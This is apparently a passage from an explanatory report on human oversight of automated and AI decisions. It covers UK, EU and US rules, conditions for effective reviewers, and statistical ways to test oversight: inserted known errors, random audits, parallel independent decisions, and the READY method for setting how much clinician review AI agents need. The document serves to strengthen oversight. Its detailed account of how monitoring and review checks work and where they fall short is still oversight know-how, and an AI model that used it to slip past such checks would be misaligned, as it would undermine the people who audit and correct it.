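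The same Act makes it easier for organisations to use solely automated decisions. For most personal data, they no longer need a contract, a law or consent to justify them. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. These rules took effect in February 2026. For non-sensitive data, human review in Britain is now mostly a backup that the affected person has to ask for.

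### Whether oversight can work

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach from the GDPR. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act doesn't generally say when a person has to step in, so both human-first arrangements and human backups can satisfy these rules.

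A signature alone wouldn't meet this standard, but a company might comply on paper without helping overseers catch many more errors. Under Article 14, for example, overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, and a supplier might try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had completed training in AI. The duty will have more effect if regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch errors.

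Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

### Fallback in the United States

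The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human where appropriate. It also called for "a fallback and escalation process" through which they could reach a person if a system failed or made an error, or if they wanted to contest its decision. The document was not legally binding, and it did not say who would judge when a human alternative was appropriate.

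Part of the idea remains in rules for the federal government's own use of AI. In April 2025, a memorandum from the White House budget office gave agencies a year to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements in some cases, and the memorandum doesn't apply to private companies. No general federal law gives Americans a right to a human decision, but narrower laws help in some areas. For example, a lender has to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether or not software made the decision.

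States have gone further. Besides the state insurance laws that let only clinicians refuse coverage, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included a right to appeal to a person where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new AI laws.

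California's privacy regulator has defined what counts as a human decision. Its rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about things like jobs, housing and loans. A business avoids the rules only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A clerk who just clicks "confirm" does not meet this test, even with the authority to change the decision.

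From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the rules must tell people about the technology and let them opt out. In many cases, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. A Californian lender can therefore have someone properly consider every application, or let its software decide and have a person review appeals. The second option will usually be cheaper, because most people who are refused never appeal.

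## How to find out whether the human check works

Someone has to measure whether an organisation's reviewers catch the machine's errors, even if the organisation has written California's definition of a human decision into their job description. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a safeguard should be judged by whether it works under the conditions in which it has to protect the patient.

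### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have an action available that would prevent the harm (causal power). She must know enough to see the risk and choose that action (epistemic access). She must be able to decide on the action and carry it out, which someone too tired or bored to pay attention can't do (self-control). She must also want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions).

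Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 commentary by researchers at Duke and at Erasmus MC, a Dutch hospital. They call for reviewers to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Authority and ability are both parts of causal power, but it is useful to separate them. The Ethiopian Airlines crew, for example, had the authority to correct the aircraft's trim but couldn't physically turn the wheel.

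The Duke list leaves out the reviewer's intentions, so a reviewer could meet all four of its conditions and still let a wrongful refusal stand. This omission matters most where the reviewer's employer gains from the machine's errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, pairs conditions like these with signs that an auditor can check. The table adapts those signs to the insurer and adds one for intentions.

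| Sterz and colleagues' condition | Nearest items in the Duke list | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority, ability to intervene | How long a reversal or halt takes in a drill, compared with the time before harm |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge, time | Share of known errors the reviewer catches working alone; share of files with all the evidence attached |
| Self-control | Time, in part | Whether she catches fewer errors late in a shift or when the queue is long |
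| Fitting intentions | None | Whether she catches wrongful refusals as often as wrongful approvals, which cost her employer money |

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. An inspector also needs records. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says that institutions should specify who reviews a decision, when they review it, what information and authority they have, and how they document it.

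### What agreement and review time leave out

Many organisations already log how often reviewers override the machine and how long each review takes. These figures take almost no effort to collect, but they are easy to misread.

A high agreement rate between reviewers and software does not show that the software is accurate. Suppose the insurer's nurses agree with 99.7% of the software's decisions, but an audit of the same decisions against the facts finds that 2% were wrong. In 10,000 decisions, the software made about 200 errors and the nurses overrode it only 30 times. Even if every override corrected an error, the nurses caught only about 15% of the errors and missed about 170.

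The same agreement rate would be excellent if the software erred on 0.3% of decisions, so it means little until someone measures the software's errors separately. If the audit found 6 errors in 300 decisions, the 95% interval for the software's error rate runs from about 0.74% to 4.3%. At 0.74%, the nurses could have caught up to two in five errors, which might be reasonable when errors are so rare. The manager has good reason to be alarmed, but should test the nurses directly before blaming them.

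A reviewer with a small caseload may never override the machine because none of those cases contained an error. If the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who has handled 500 has a 61% chance of never having seen an error. Ghanem's claim that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing is therefore too hasty for small caseloads.

Review times can reveal the worst cases, such as Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per claim, but not whether a slower reviewer used her own judgement. A median of three minutes can also hide thousands of files that took two seconds, so an inspector should look at the full distribution of review times. The inspector should also check whether long files take longer to review than short ones.

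### Inserting known errors

The insurer can measure what share of errors the nurses catch by putting files with known errors into their queue. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

If a nurse catches 35 of 50 inserted errors, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81% (Wilson's method). If she caught 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. If she caught 30 of 50 the next quarter, the drop to 60% could easily be due to chance. Fifty files are enough to tell a nearly useless check from a good one, but not to rank two nurses whose catch rates differ by five points. The test also needs some files without errors, because a nurse who objected to everything would catch all 50 errors.

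The choice of test errors can matter more than their number. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the machine's own errors by the rate at which she misses errors from another source. The nurse described earlier errs on 10% of files in general but on half of those the software gets wrong, so her ratio would be about 5, and a test built from invented errors would make her look far better than she is. The insurer would do better to test her with the software's real past mistakes, although it can use only those that somebody discovered.

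Inserted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. People object more readily when errors are common, so if the insurer inserts many test files at once, the nurse may score better than she would on an ordinary day. Ghanem wants reviewers to see test errors regularly so that they practise checking. If the insurer inserts a few test files at a steady rate all year, any extra alertness also helps real patients.

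### Auditing decisions that nobody reviewed

Inserting errors doesn't test the decisions that never reach a reviewer. To check those, someone has to pick automatic decisions at random and examine each one from scratch.

Suppose the insurer audits 300 automatic decisions and finds no error. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at higher error rates it would be lower. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions audited, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions.

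An error rate of about 1% can still mean many errors. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, nobody reviewed 79,200 of them, and 800 of those were wrong. An audit of 300 of the unreviewed decisions would find no errors about one time in 20.

A sample of 300 cases is almost useless for finding very rare errors. In the German study PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 exams that software had tagged as normal, so a random sample of 300 of those exams would almost certainly have included none of the cancers.

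The auditor also needs better evidence than the software had, for example from a phone call to the clinic, or she will repeat any error that came from an incomplete file.

### Letting person and machine decide separately

Before relying on either the software or the nurses, the insurer can run a trial in which each decides every case without seeing the other's answer. Only the nurses' decisions take effect, and independent experts establish the right answers afterwards.

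Suppose the trial covers 2,000 files. The software is wrong on 40 and the nurses are wrong on 100, including 20 that the software also gets wrong. The nurses' own judgement would therefore correct only half of the software's errors. The software is right on the other 80 files that the nurses get wrong, so the insurer can look for kinds of file that it should leave to the software.

To save money, the insurer might ask the experts to look only at disagreements. The experts would then miss the 20 shared errors and estimate the software's error rate at 1% instead of 2%, so they should also examine a random sample of the files on which both agreed.

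The nurses in such a trial never see the software's recommendation, so it can't sway them. It might once they see it in daily use, so the insurer still needs to test them with inserted errors after the launch.

### How much review two similar agents need

Chatrath and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI developed READY, a procedure for working out how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a set reliability. In their clinical-audit test, each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence. The researchers used 375 cases to choose a confidence threshold below which an answer would go to a clinician, then tested that threshold, unchanged, on another 375 cases.

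Let k be the share of cases the agent keeps, a the share of those it gets right, and s the share of referred cases that are right after review. The reliability of the whole system is then

ka + (1 − k)s

A system passes only if a cautious estimate of its average, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval, reaches the target.

The two almost equally accurate agents mentioned earlier were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose scores differed by one case on the first 375. GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Sonnet 5 to pass at the 76% target, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Calculating from the published figures gives an accuracy of about 84% for Sonnet 5 on the cases it kept, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

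No clinician reviewed any of these cases. The researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the referred cases right, and the size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption and on the target.

| Target reliability | Assumed success of clinicians | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 90% | 12.0% | 12.5% (failed the final test) |
| 76% | 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
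| 80% | 90% | 41.6% | 59.2% |
| 76% | 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 76% | 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review in every row. The gap ranges from half a percentage point if clinicians are perfect to 27 points when they are least reliable.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculated how accurate the clinicians would have to be for each system to meet the 76% target at its chosen threshold. They would need to get 67.7% of referred cases right for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An organisation can compare these figures with its own reviewers' accuracy on referred cases. This accuracy differs from the share of errors reviewers catch, because many referred answers are already right.

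Other results show that comparing agents at a single target can be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors, yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9% and MiniMax 33.9%. Agents tend to report confidence in a few round numbers, so Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. GLM-5.2 averaged 76.2% with a review rate of 10.9%, but it failed because its cautious estimate was 72.5%.

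A target of 76% allows almost one wrong answer in four, which few hospitals would accept. More review also could not have raised any of these systems above 90%, the success rate assumed for the clinicians.

### When to change the arrangement

The measurements are most useful in combination, because the same number of errors can call for opposite responses.

| What the measurements show | Sensible response |
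|---|---|
| The machine rarely errs on cases nobody sees, and reviewers seldom improve on it | Let it decide more cases, and move staff from review to audits |
| Its errors cluster in one kind of case | Refer that kind of case, or correct the rule behind the errors |
| Reviewers catch errors when they judge alone but miss them after seeing the machine's answer | Hide the answer until they have recorded their own |
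| Reviewers miss the errors even when they judge alone | Give them better evidence or training, or stop using the machine for those cases |

Having people make the first decision again would do little good in the case shown in the last row, because they could not recognise the errors.

An organisation should write its rules for changing the arrangement before it sees the results. Suppose the insurer tolerates errors in 1% of automatic decisions and audits 300 a month. It plans to automate more after a month with no errors, and less after a month with seven or more. If the true rate were 1%, seven or more errors would occur in only about 3% of months. Over a year at that rate, however, the insurer would have a 45% chance of at least one month with no errors and a 33% chance of at least one month with seven or more. It should therefore name in advance the audit it will base the decision on,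 or pool several months. For the same reason, Chatrath and colleagues forbid anyone to adjust a threshold using the cases reserved for the final test.

The consequences of an error matter as well as its frequency. Ghanem would allow full automation where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, an independent check exists, and an attacker can't manipulate the inputs. He would require a person's approval where the harm is serious or irreversible and there is time for a proper review. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly suggests that an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls beforehand.

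Ghanem also predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample will catch more errors than having a person approve every case. Nobody has tested this directly, and simple arithmetic suggests the opposite. If a machine makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, an audit of 5% will include about 100 of them, while tired reviewers who catch only 15% of the errors will stop 300. The audit does better only if it leads someone to fix the cause. In Michigan, averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals in one group of fraud cases, so even a small audit that exposed this practice could have prevented thousands of false accusations.

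Returning to human-first decisions makes most sense when the old measurements no longer apply. Under READY, a material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases requires a complete new test. People can decide the affected cases until the new results arrive. Performance can also change while the software stays the same, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out, so an organisation needs regular audits too.

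People can take work back from an automated system only if they can still do it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes in its definition of meaningful oversight that clinicians can proceed safely when the system is unavailable. Ghanem recommends scheduled practice without the machine and regular tests of unaided performance. Having enough staff matters as much as skill. An insurer with enough nurses to read a fifth of its files can't immediately have them decide every case, but they could take over all refusals or all cases involving one type of treatment.

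### Who should be able to change it

According to former employees, EviCore adjusted its threshold without its clients' knowledge when it wasn't saving enough money. To address this kind of problem, Ghanem proposes a named "accountable owner" who sets the limits of automation and is independent of the team that builds or runs the system. Every decision to widen those limits is recorded under the owner's name. The owner's pay would also have to be independent of the savings, or the insurer would still have the same conflict of interest.

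Staff should need less permission to narrow automation than to widen it, because the people who notice a fault first are often junior. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes software that handles some prostate MRI scans by itself. If an image is poor or the output doesn't fit the scan, the user should send the case to a radiologist and record why. Similarly, a nurse or auditor at the insurer could be allowed to send single files to a human reviewer and, in an emergency, to pause automatic refusals. Pausing automatic approvals would need more care, since patients would wait longer for treatment.

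Under the Lancet proposal that Pakenham-Walsh summarises, communities could suspend a system. They would have no cost savings to protect, but they would need to see the audit results to use that power well.

### The cost of testing, and decisions without a known answer

A nurse needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to review 50 test files at four minutes each, and reviewers may object that they need this time for real patients. An audit of 300 automatic decisions at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Reviewing the 20,800 referred files in the earlier example would take almost 1,400 hours at four minutes each, so the audit would add only about 7% to find out whether those hours prevent many errors.

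Testing also makes patients wait while nurses read invented files, and a test decision could take effect by accident. The insurer can reduce both problems by testing in quiet periods and blocking test files from producing letters. It should also tell nurses that it inserts errors, without saying which files contain them. If it punishes nurses for missed errors, they will protect themselves by objecting more often to decisions that are sound.

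Human review is harder to test when decisions have no known right answer. A parole board never learns what a prisoner it kept in custody would have done if released. An auditor can still check whether reviewers catch clear faults, such as another person's criminal record in the file or the use of a rule that doesn't apply. Reviewers probably catch subtler faults less often, but a low catch rate for clear ones would still be a serious warning.

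Auditors can also check how the machine reached its answer, because an agent that gets the right answer by faulty steps may do worse on the next case. Chatrath and colleagues counted a right answer as a failure if the agent's work had a serious defect, and success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points.

When cases require judgement, several experts can decide the same ones separately. If they agree with each other 85% of the time and with the machine 84% of the time, the machine's answers fall within the normal range of expert opinion, though the experts and the machine may share a prejudice. If the experts split evenly on whether a child should live with a relative, no audit can establish that either answer was wrong. The case for having a person decide then rests on who has the right to make that choice, not on how many errors that person would catch.
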